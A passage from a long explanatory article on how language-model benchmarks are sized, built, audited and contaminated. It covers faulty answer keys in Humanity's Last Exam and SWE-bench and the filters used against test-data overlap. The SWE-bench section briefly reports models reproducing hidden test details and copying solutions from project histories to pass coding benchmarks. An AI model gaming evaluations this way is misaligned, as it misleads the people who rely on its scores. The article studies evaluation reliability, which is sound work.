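### Separate scores or a random sample

Suppose a model has 10,000 unrelated abilities. An evaluator who wants a reliable score for each ability has to write items for every one. But to estimate the model's average accuracy, the evaluator can draw 400 abilities at random and write one item for each. At 80 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is about four points, and it would be about the same if there were a million abilities.

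Yu and colleagues say a few hundred combinations are enough for a reliable score, although their lists allow about 408 million combinations of four skills and a topic. Including every skill at least once takes more prompts, but still far fewer than testing every combination. With 10,000 skills and two random skills per prompt, covering every skill would take about 49,000 prompts on average, compared with 50 million to test every pair.

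An average score can hide serious failures. If a model fails completely at 100 of its 10,000 abilities, its average falls by only one percentage point. A random sample of 400 abilities would include about four of those failures and miss the other 96. This may be acceptable if the missed abilities concern obscure trivia, but if one of them is recognizing a dangerous drug interaction, a hospital needs to test it separately, however well the model does on everything else. Random sampling also requires a list of abilities, and nobody has a complete list for a large model.

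Step 3 is therefore true only for abilities that are important enough to need their own score. More training data can increase the number of these abilities by making a model useful for more jobs. The number can also increase without further training, for example when a hospital starts using an old model to summarize patients' notes. But a developer might double the training data for a translation program and still need only the existing translation tests.

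### What three versions of the rule would demand

"Proportional" could refer to tokens, skills or combinations of skills, and the resulting test sets differ enormously in size.

Under an 80/20 split between training and test data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would require 8.25 trillion test tokens, or 82.5 billion questions of 100 tokens each.

The second version tests each of 10,000 skills with 400 items, enough for a margin of about four points per skill at 80 per cent accuracy:

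10,000 × 400 = 4 million items

The third version tests every pair of those skills with 400 items:

(10,000 × 9,999 / 2) × 400 ≈ 20 billion items

The table assumes that the model writes 1,000 tokens per answer and that a million tokens cost $10.

| Version | Test items | Tokens in the answers | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 split | 82.5 billion | 82.5 trillion | $825 million |
| Every skill | 4 million | 4 billion | $40,000 |
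| Every pair of skills | 20 billion | 20 trillion | $200 million |

With automatic grading, only the test of every skill is practical. It needs 4 million items, 285 times as many as MMLU has, but programs or language models could write that many short questions. Even at a dollar each, checking them would cost $4 million, which a large developer could afford. Writing 4 million agent tasks, however, would cost $60 billion at Nick Heiner's estimate of $15,000 per coding task, not counting the cost of running them.

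A program could generate prompts for every pair of skills, but the answers alone would cost more than the $50 million to $100 million that the EvalEval Coalition gives as the cost of training a leading model. Testing every group of three skills would take about 67 trillion items, twice the number of tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A random sample of pairs would be enough to estimate the average score across all pairs, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

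The main obstacle to the 80/20 split is that nobody could verify the answers to 82.5 billion questions. The split would be feasible if the test consisted of ordinary text, because the correct answer is then the next token in the text. Predicting a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so testing on 8.25 trillion tokens would add roughly 8 per cent to the computation for pretraining. But the test would measure only text prediction, and far more precisely than anyone needs.

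The score from automatic grading also depends heavily on the grader. When Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat earned full marks on 28 per cent of combinations of two skills. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded its own answers, the figure was 90 per cent. It also graded other models leniently, especially those in its own family. Human graders were not an easy alternative, because in a small trial five researchers disagreed with one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

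### Testing on each new batch of training data

In one sense, proportional testing already happens during pretraining. The model predicts the tokens in one batch of text at a time, and the training program calculates the loss before adjusting the parameters. If the model has never seen the batch before, the loss is a test result, since the batch has not yet influenced the model. A model trained once on 33 trillion distinct tokens is therefore also tested on 33 trillion tokens, a ratio of one to one.

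Progressive validation uses each example first to test the model and then to train it. Blum, Kalai and Langford proposed it in *Beating the Hold-Out* and proved that Hoeffding's bound applies just as it does to a holdout set of the same size. The results are not independent of one another, because each example changes the model tested on the next one, but each example is independent of the model it tests, which is enough for the proof. The average result describes all the successive models rather than the final one, so for a long training run, results on the most recent batches are a better guide to the finished model.

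Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, uses the same reasoning to explain why large language models show little overfitting in pretraining. For a batch of B tokens, the loss is

batch loss = −(1/B) × (sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens)

If a training batch is a fresh sample from the source, the model's expected loss on that batch equals its loss on unlimited text from the source. Reducing this expected loss directly improves performance on new text. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) reported that overfitting does not occur when a model sees its training data only once.

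The situation is different when a model sees the same examples many times. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) compares language models with image models trained on CIFAR, two small image datasets. The first pass through CIFAR is only 0.5 per cent of training. By the end, the image models fit their training images almost perfectly, and the version with the highest training loss had the lowest test loss.

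#### The need for new text

Progressive validation works only if the text is new to the model, and developers increasingly have trouble ensuring that. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), they have exhausted the high-quality public text and now have to train on some of it more than once. Near-copies of documents also survive the filters that remove duplicates. If a tenth of a batch repeats earlier text, and the model's loss is 1 on that part and 2 on the rest, the batch loss is 1.9, although the loss on new text is 2.

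A reworded document may still be a duplicate. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared how documents with the same meaning, such as translations, would change a model's parameters in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. The more capable the model, the more similar the changes were. A French translation of an English article is mostly new text for a small model but closer to a second copy for a large one, so the no-duplicates condition becomes harder to meet as models improve.

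A developer can look for the effect of repetition by comparing a model's loss on training text with its loss on unseen text, but a small gap does not prove that the model is good. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained small models on a billion distinct tokens of web text, repeated in different orders. Repeating each portion several times in a row nearly eliminated the gap but made the models worse at predicting new text.

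The batches also have to be a random sample from the source the developer cares about. If the developer leaves most of the mathematical text until the end of training, the final batches mainly measure how well the model predicts it.

#### What the loss leaves out

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. If a false medical claim appears on many websites, a model reduces its loss by giving that claim a high probability. Predicting a correct answer also does not reduce the loss if the text gives a different one.

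An average over all tokens can also hide important mistakes. Arora and Goyal use a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A model that cannot identify who "they" refers to might give each group a probability of one half. On a question about the sentence, that adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Averaged over a 1,000-token article, the same mistake adds only about 0.0007. Most of the average loss comes from the many ways people can continue a text, which no model can predict. In the scaling formula that Arora and Goyal cite, increasing the training data from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.09.

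Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to how helpful or safe the finished model will be, because post-training can change its behaviour with very little data. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's harmful choices on their test with 85 million tokens, which is less than 0.0003 per cent of a 33-trillion-token training set.

Reinforcement learning allows a form of progressive validation that measures correctness. A model's first attempt at a graded task, made before any training on that task, serves as a test. The Institute of Foundation Models' 38,000 coding tasks could each provide one such result without a separate test run. The results would apply only to similar tasks and would be only as accurate as the grading programs.

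## How test sets are built and checked

Mistakes in building a test set can distort a score more than having too few items. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected its faulty questions and answers, and the scores of seven leading models rose by about nine percentage points on average. The margin of error from using only 2,500 questions is about two points. Adding more questions with the same kinds of faults would have reduced that margin but not the nine-point error.

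The people who build a test set state what they want to measure, choose a source, write or collect the items, and decide how to grade the answers. They then have people solve the items, remove those that are faulty or too easy, divide the rest into public and private parts, and document the result. Each step has a typical error that biases the score.

### Stating what to measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task used to measure it, and the metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. About 78 per cent of the articles defined their phenomenon,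 but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common with terms like "harmlessness".

The typical error is to name a benchmark more broadly than its items justify. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school competition. Because AIME forbids calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers and would overstate the model's general mathematical ability.

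Scores can also be too low because the items require an unrelated skill. About 21 per cent of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format. On these, a model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket loses the point. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

### Three sources of items

The easiest way to build a test set is to reuse existing material. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, were taken from the history of code repositories. Examinations and earlier benchmarks are other common sources. Builders risk choosing material because it is easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12 per cent of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available datasets, and only 7 per cent drew all their items at random from a defined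 range. Scores also tend to be too high if the solutions are public, because models may have trained on them.

Some test sets consist of new items written by experts. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath has 338 problems, and GDPval has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. New items are less likely to be in the training data, but their quality depends on how the builders reward the writers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) offered co-authorship to everyone with an accepted question and listed them in order of how many they had accepted. This rewarded writers for getting many questions past the filters, and a question with a wrong answer key can pass a filter that selects questions models fail.

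A third approach is to use work that someone has already paid for. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and graders judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Unlike most exam questions, these projects are work that someone wanted done. But clients mainly give freelancers projects that they can describe in a self-contained brief. Work that depends on colleagues and unwritten knowledge is largely missing, so the score could overstate how much of all office work an agent can do. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use complete real-world tasks.

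### Fixing the grading

About 81 per cent of those benchmarks used exact matching for at least some items. Exact matching lowers scores because it marks "one half" wrong if the key has "0.5". FrontierMath reduces this problem by asking for a short Python function that returns the answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The grader receives a number or a mathematical expression instead of a sentence.

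Using a language model as the judge is more flexible but can reward style. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes an item about business etiquette in Japan with two candidate answers. The answer labelled as better falsely states that women are expected to lead business meetings. The other gives sound advice on hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality, but a model that chooses it is marked wrong. Land and Bikel attribute the label to an automatic judge's preference for longer answers.

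For GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

### Having people solve the items

If nobody has solved a test item, its builders cannot tell whether it is hard or impossible. About a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with people. Reading an item without solving it is a weaker check. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

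Suppose a share f of the items have a wrong key. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly, and on a share m of the faulty ones it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

measured score = (1 − f) × a + f × m

If 10 per cent of a test set's answer keys are wrong, a model that gets 98 per cent of the correctly keyed items right and never matches a wrong key scores 88.2 per cent. A weaker model that gets 95 per cent of the correctly keyed items right but matches 30 per cent of the wrong keys scores 88.5 per cent and ranks higher. Wrong keys therefore matter most among the highest-scoring models, where the real differences are small.

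Land and Bikel tested several reward models, which score other models' answers during post-training. Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78 per cent of the benchmark labels they had identified as wrong, while similar models matched 38 per cent. It may have trained on the benchmark's items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

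### Removing faulty and easy items

Benchmark builders often discard questions that current models answer correctly, to leave room for improvement. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, tried the questions on models including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. Experts then reviewed 13,000 questions, and the first public release included 3,000 of them.

This filter concentrates errors. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models answer 80 per cent of the sound ones correctly. The filter removes those and leaves 190 sound questions. It keeps almost all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question looks like a failure:

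50 / (50 + 190) ≈ 21 per cent

Removing the questions that models answer correctly can raise a test set's error rate. Suppose 5 per cent of the questions are faulty, and models correctly answer 80 per cent of the sound questions but none of the faulty ones. After the answered questions are removed, 21 per cent of the remaining set is faulty. If the models could answer 95 per cent of the sound questions, about half of the remaining set would be faulty. The remaining questions therefore need more checking as models improve.

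Filtering also makes the questions unrepresentative. One question in Humanity's Last Exam is about how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. A model that scores 40 per cent on such questions would not necessarily fail 60 per cent of the questions academics normally ask. The models used as filters start with artificially low scores because the questions they answered correctly were removed.

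Test questions designed to be hard for models may not stay hard. Open Evals, a guide from an evaluation team at Hugging Face, describes a 2018 set of school science questions whose wrong options were chosen to mislead systems that rely on which words occur together. These questions were hard for models until about 2022, but the guide now recommends such older sets only for experiments and for checking models during pretraining.

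### Error rates in answer keys

Measured error rates in test sets range from a few per cent to over 40, partly because auditors count different things. At the low end, *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96 per cent. It also cites an audit of fourteen Arabic benchmarks that removed at most 3.1 per cent of the items from any one.

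Humanity's Last Exam has many errors. The research company FutureHouse checked its 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent. The other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that a question could be included only if models failed it. In a later check, the exam's makers found an error rate of 18 per cent.

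Zhai and colleagues checked the whole exam. They found 668 questions sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect the score, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong keys. Their results allow a better estimate. Scores rose by about 34 points on the text-only items with a revised question or answer, and by about 9 points on all text-only items. If the other items were unchanged, the revised ones made up

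9 / 34 ≈ 26 per cent

One of the wrong answer keys was for a question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second model accepts a draft when both are the same model. The correct answer is "always", but the key had a lower rate, which came from treating small numerical differences between computing routines on a graphics processor as a property of the method.

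| Test set | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen Arabic benchmarks | up to 3.1% | Items removed from any one benchmark |
| ArabicMMLU | about 4% | Points lost to wrong keys |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only | about 26% | Items with a revised question or answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | about 30% | Answers contradicted by published research |
| FrontierMath | 42% | Problems corrected or removed |

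The corrections did not change the order of the seven models on Humanity's Last Exam, and the ranking on FrontierMath had also stayed similar. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes one of the seven models, but that model's score rose slightly less than average. Errors on this scale therefore seem to undermine claims about how much a model knows more than they undermine comparisons between models, except when the scores are close.

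Models' answers can help auditors find wrong keys. Land and Bikel used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks and extended item response theory, the method behind tinyBenchmarks, with two more numbers for each item:

probability of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−s(θ − b)))

As before, θ stands for ability, b for difficulty and s for sharpness. The new numbers are c, the probability that a very weak model matches the key, and d, the probability that a very strong one does. On a sound item d is close to 1. On an item with a wrong key, stronger models match the key less often. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fit better.

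The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items, and 81 per cent of these were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. That 3 per cent is about 550 items, so the method seems to find only a little over half of the faulty ones. A language model decided which items were faulty by combining several models' judgements, so these rates are approximate.

A simple majority of models is a less reliable sign that the answer key is wrong. In an audit of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. A language model then checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources. It found the key wrong in 24 per cent of cases and right in 65 per cent, so the models had usually made the same mistake. Land and Bikel also found that counting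 disagreement among all models worked less well than looking at only the ten strongest.

Errors in answer keys can persist for years because test set builders copy items from older benchmarks. Land and Bikel traced errors in newer test sets back to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and some of these errors reappeared in many generated variants of one item.

### Dividing and documenting the set

Builders often publish some test items to show what the test is like and keep the rest private so that developers cannot train on them. If the public items are easier, models will score higher on them even without a leak, and the gap will look like contamination. Dividing the items at random avoids this. Some developers can also have access to private items that others do not. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems.

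Poor documentation makes it hard to explain why two published scores differ. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) graded how fully benchmark papers described their test runs. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older question sets averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the model. Ghaderi did all the grading alone in one pass, so the exact figures could change with more graders.

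Missing details about how a test was run can affect the score more than the choice of model does. In 2024, GPT-4 solved between 2.7 and 28.3 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The number of tasks used can also vary. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch uses 484, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers.

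### SWE-bench Verified from release to retirement

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task comes from a problem that developers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes its own fix. The grader runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with tests of features that should keep working. The model cannot see any of these tests.

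Many of the tasks in SWE-bench were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one that required a warning message to match exactly the wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. It discarded a task if any reviewer reported a serious fault, which removed 68 per cent. From the remaining tasks, about 540, it chose 500, including as many of the long ones as possible. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33 per cent on the new one.

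SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability that developers reported when they released new models. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 per cent, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

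In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that named the function differently failed.

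In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things the task had not requested. One task described a mathematical function that missed a solution to an equation. The original developers had fixed that problem and two others in a single change, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the problem described but failed because of the other two.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Even if all the other tasks were sound, though, 82 faulty tasks would be 16 per cent of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI had once estimated. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be

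(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6 per cent

The best models were already within three points of that limit. Above it, a higher score might mainly reflect information about what the hidden tests required. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task did not explain, and the model's reasoning included that setting, which came from a later version of the software. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced original fixes or task details for some items. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

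OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for less than five months. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. A review assisted by AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

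The second audit also found tests that were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. Weak tests raise scores. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many of them because it examined only tasks that a model often failed, and an audit limited to failures mostly finds errors that lower scores.

OpenAI attributes many of the faults to developers writing tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions, and not to define every acceptable solution. Careful screening reduced the problem but did not remove it, and OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

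### Whether benchmarks measure what their names claim

A programming test with perfect graders could still be a poor measure of "software engineering". Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability it is meant to represent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Bean and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the articles they reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended phenomenon, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately.

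*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats validity as a property of a conclusion, not of a test. Anyone drawing a conclusion from a score should state the conclusion precisely, list its assumptions, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion accordingly. A low score needs the same care as a high one. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did poorly. This could mean that such events are fundamentally unpredictable, that the sample was too small, or that the data lacked the important causes.

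Moritz Hardt takes a more favourable view of benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and argues that they have driven progress anyway. Both can be true if benchmarks serve mainly to compare methods, since rankings have held up after large corrections to the answer keys. However, a company deciding whether a model can do a job needs to know more than how it ranks.

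In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who reorganizes a team around a model after seeing it score 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and what the builders did to limit leaks. It would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

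The rule would also apply to companies' internal tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on one such test, Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about its contents or how it was checked. Ganhotra also criticizes OpenAI for publishing the findings of its 2026 audits without the verdict on each task, which prevents others from checking the findings or calculating a score on only the sound tasks.

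An audit trail would not have prevented the failure of SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, OpenAI published its reviewers' labels and instructions and warned that models had probably been trained on the tasks. The remaining faults became apparent only after stronger models kept failing the same tasks, so an audit trail would need regular updates. Publishing the hidden requirements would also give future models information they need to pass, such as the name `get_annotation`. Adding that name to the task description instead would give every model the same information and remove the fault.

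## When test items or their equivalents appear in training data

Filters can find word-for-word copies of test items in training data, but they miss nearly all training examples that pose the same problem in different words. In experiments on models with seven to nine billion parameters, training on such examples raised scores by about ten points, even on test items that had no equivalent in the data. A high score may therefore show that the model has practised one type of question, and be weaker evidence of the broader ability the benchmark is named after.

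### Four degrees of overlap

Suppose a test item reads, "A baker sells 12 loaves at £3 each. How much does she earn?" A training set could overlap with this item to four different degrees.

| Degree | Training example |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question, perhaps with different formatting |
| Near copy | "A baker sells 12 loaves for £3 each. How much money does she earn?" |
| Semantic duplicate | "Cinema tickets cost £3. What do a dozen cost?" |
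| Same kind of task | "A bus carries 40 people and 15 get off. How many are left?" |

Exact copies, near copies and semantic duplicates of test items in training data all count as contamination, and the boundaries between them are loose. A semantic duplicate has the same logic as the test item, so a model that learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the test item. Training on the same kind of task is not contamination, since a developer who wants a model to do arithmetic has to train it on arithmetic. But a model trained more on that kind of task will outscore an equally strong model trained on it less.

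Exact copies of test items turn up even in training data that developers have filtered. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a model from the research institute AI2. The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test set. The score AI2 reported on this test rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during reinforcement learning, probably because of the copies. AI2 has since corrected the error.

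### Why larger training sets contain more test items

Test items can get into training data in several ways without anyone cheating. The Institute of Foundation Models lists web pages that quote test items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues add that many benchmarks reuse existing public text, such as Wikipedia articles. Also, when evaluators send test questions to a company's model, the company may store the questions and later train on them.

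Each additional document is another chance for a copy to slip in. Let q be the probability that a random document contains a copy of a particular test item. The probability of at least one copy among N documents is

1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−qN)

If each document has a one in 10 billion chance of containing a test item, a training set of 1 billion documents has about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. With 10 billion documents the chance is 63 per cent, and with 100 billion it is almost 100 per cent. A filter that removes nine out of ten copies divides the chance per document by ten, which offsets only a tenfold increase in data. These calculations treat documents as independent, so they overstate the risk if copies cluster on a few websites. They do not apply to items that nobody has published.

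Semantic duplicates are more likely than exact copies because there are so many ways to pose the same problem. Synthetic data adds more of these duplicates. For K2-Horizon, the Institute of Foundation Models had a language model write 259 million programming tasks, each based on one of 1,304 standard implementations of algorithms and data structures. Basic programming benchmarks also use standard algorithms and data structures, so some of these tasks are very likely equivalent to test items. They would be hard to recognize from their wording, since even tasks based on the same algorithm shared only about 1 per cent of their five-word sequences on average.

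Translation multiplies copies in a similar way. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes translating a sample of 155 million English web documents into as many as 36 languages to create training data. If one of those documents quotes a test question, the training data may also contain the question in dozens of other languages, and a search for the English wording will not find those copies.

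### How an overlap filter works

The standard filter looks for runs of consecutive words that a training document shares with a test item. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020. A typical filter works as follows:

1. Break each test item into all its runs of n consecutive words or tokens.
2. Build an index that lists, for each run, the test items that contain it.
3. Go through the training data and look up every run of length n in the index.
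4. Score each match by how closely the document matches the test item.
5. Delete the documents that score above a threshold.

Some filters skip the scoring and act on any shared run.

A search with a smaller n finds more altered copies of test items but also produces more false alarms. A question of 20 words contains eight runs of 13 words, and all eight include the eighth to thirteenth words, so changing any one of those six words leaves no match. The same question contains 13 runs of eight words, and changing the tenth word still leaves five of them intact. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports a search for shared runs of eight tokens that flagged three of the 500 problems in a mathematics benchmark. All three were false alarms caused by stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

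A recent example is the filter for K2-Horizon, which the Institute of Foundation Models adapted from an open-source AI2 tool. For questions, the filter looks for shared runs of eight tokens, then extends each match token by token in the document. Rarer runs add more to the score, and shorter test items require a closer match. The filter scores the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately, so a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies all of them. The institute deleted whole documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

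The institute scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. In the main count, this removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 85 per cent of the matches, while GPQA Diamond had none. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026 per cent of its documents. Most matches were nearly exact copies, and the institute acknowledges that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated items.

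The 13-word rule is also still used. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small language model, combines it with a second check for similarity between training and test texts. The combined filter removed 23 training examples, and the report calls the result "not a proof of zero contamination".

A match can also be harmless. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) searched samples of four web collections for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3 per cent of their items, but in one collection, 11 per cent of the items in BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, had a match. Those matches came from the reading passages, which the model receives during the test anyway, and did not reveal the answers.

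### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues compared texts by meaning to find duplicates that share no wording with a test item. They used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embedded a 1 per cent sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the post-training data they examined, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test problem, they took candidates from the 0.1 per cent of training texts with the most similar embeddings. A language model then judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model checked the ones it flagged.

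The search covered two programming benchmarks. Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 76 per cent of a set of 468 contest problems from the website Codeforces. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing.

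These shares depend on how many candidates the judge examined. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, even a 1 per cent error rate would leave 63 per cent of problems with at least one false duplicate. The second check should have removed many such errors. Counting only the closest candidate for each problem avoids most of the remaining risk, and on that basis about 90 per cent of MBPP problems and 28 per cent of the Codeforces problems had a duplicate. The shares could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search left out 99 per cent of the pretraining data.

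The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because flattening a list is a routine exercise that a programming model's training set would be expected to include. Harder Codeforces problems were less likely to have a duplicate.

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed. The table shows the share that each would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
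|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (matching strings of 50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (runs of 13 words) | 6.1% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.8% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.57% |

Lower thresholds would not solve the problem, because most of these pairs share almost no wording. Deleting every text with a similar embedding would remove too much, because even among candidates with a similarity above 0.8, 15 to 40 per cent were not duplicates. A similarity of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

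### How duplicates change a score

Finding duplicates of test items in training data does not show that they raise a model's score, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect. They split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. On 250 murder mysteries from the reasoning benchmark MuSR, the model originally scored 66 per cent. After training on exact copies of half the mysteries, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 88 per cent on those and 87 per cent on the other half. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores about as much. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates made little difference.

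The model gained almost as much on mysteries it had never seen, so it had mostly learned how to solve this type of puzzle instead of memorizing answers. On MBPP, however, training on exact copies of half the problems raised the score by 17 points on that half and 2 points on the other. Training on semantic duplicates raised the scores by 9 and 7 points, respectively. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one version lowered the score by almost nine points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so that experiment had no uncontaminated baseline.

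A second experiment used what Spiesberger and colleagues consider a realistic amount of contamination. In Olmo 3's data, 40 per cent of the closest 0.1 per cent of texts were duplicates of a given MBPP problem, which gives

0.4 × 0.001 = 4 in 10,000

In one experiment, researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples each for up to ten passes. In the contaminated version of the data, 500 of the examples were semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each, while the clean version had none. After ten passes, the contaminated models did better than the clean ones on another 125 mysteries that had no duplicates in the data.

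| Model | Lead on mysteries with duplicates | Lead on mysteries without duplicates |
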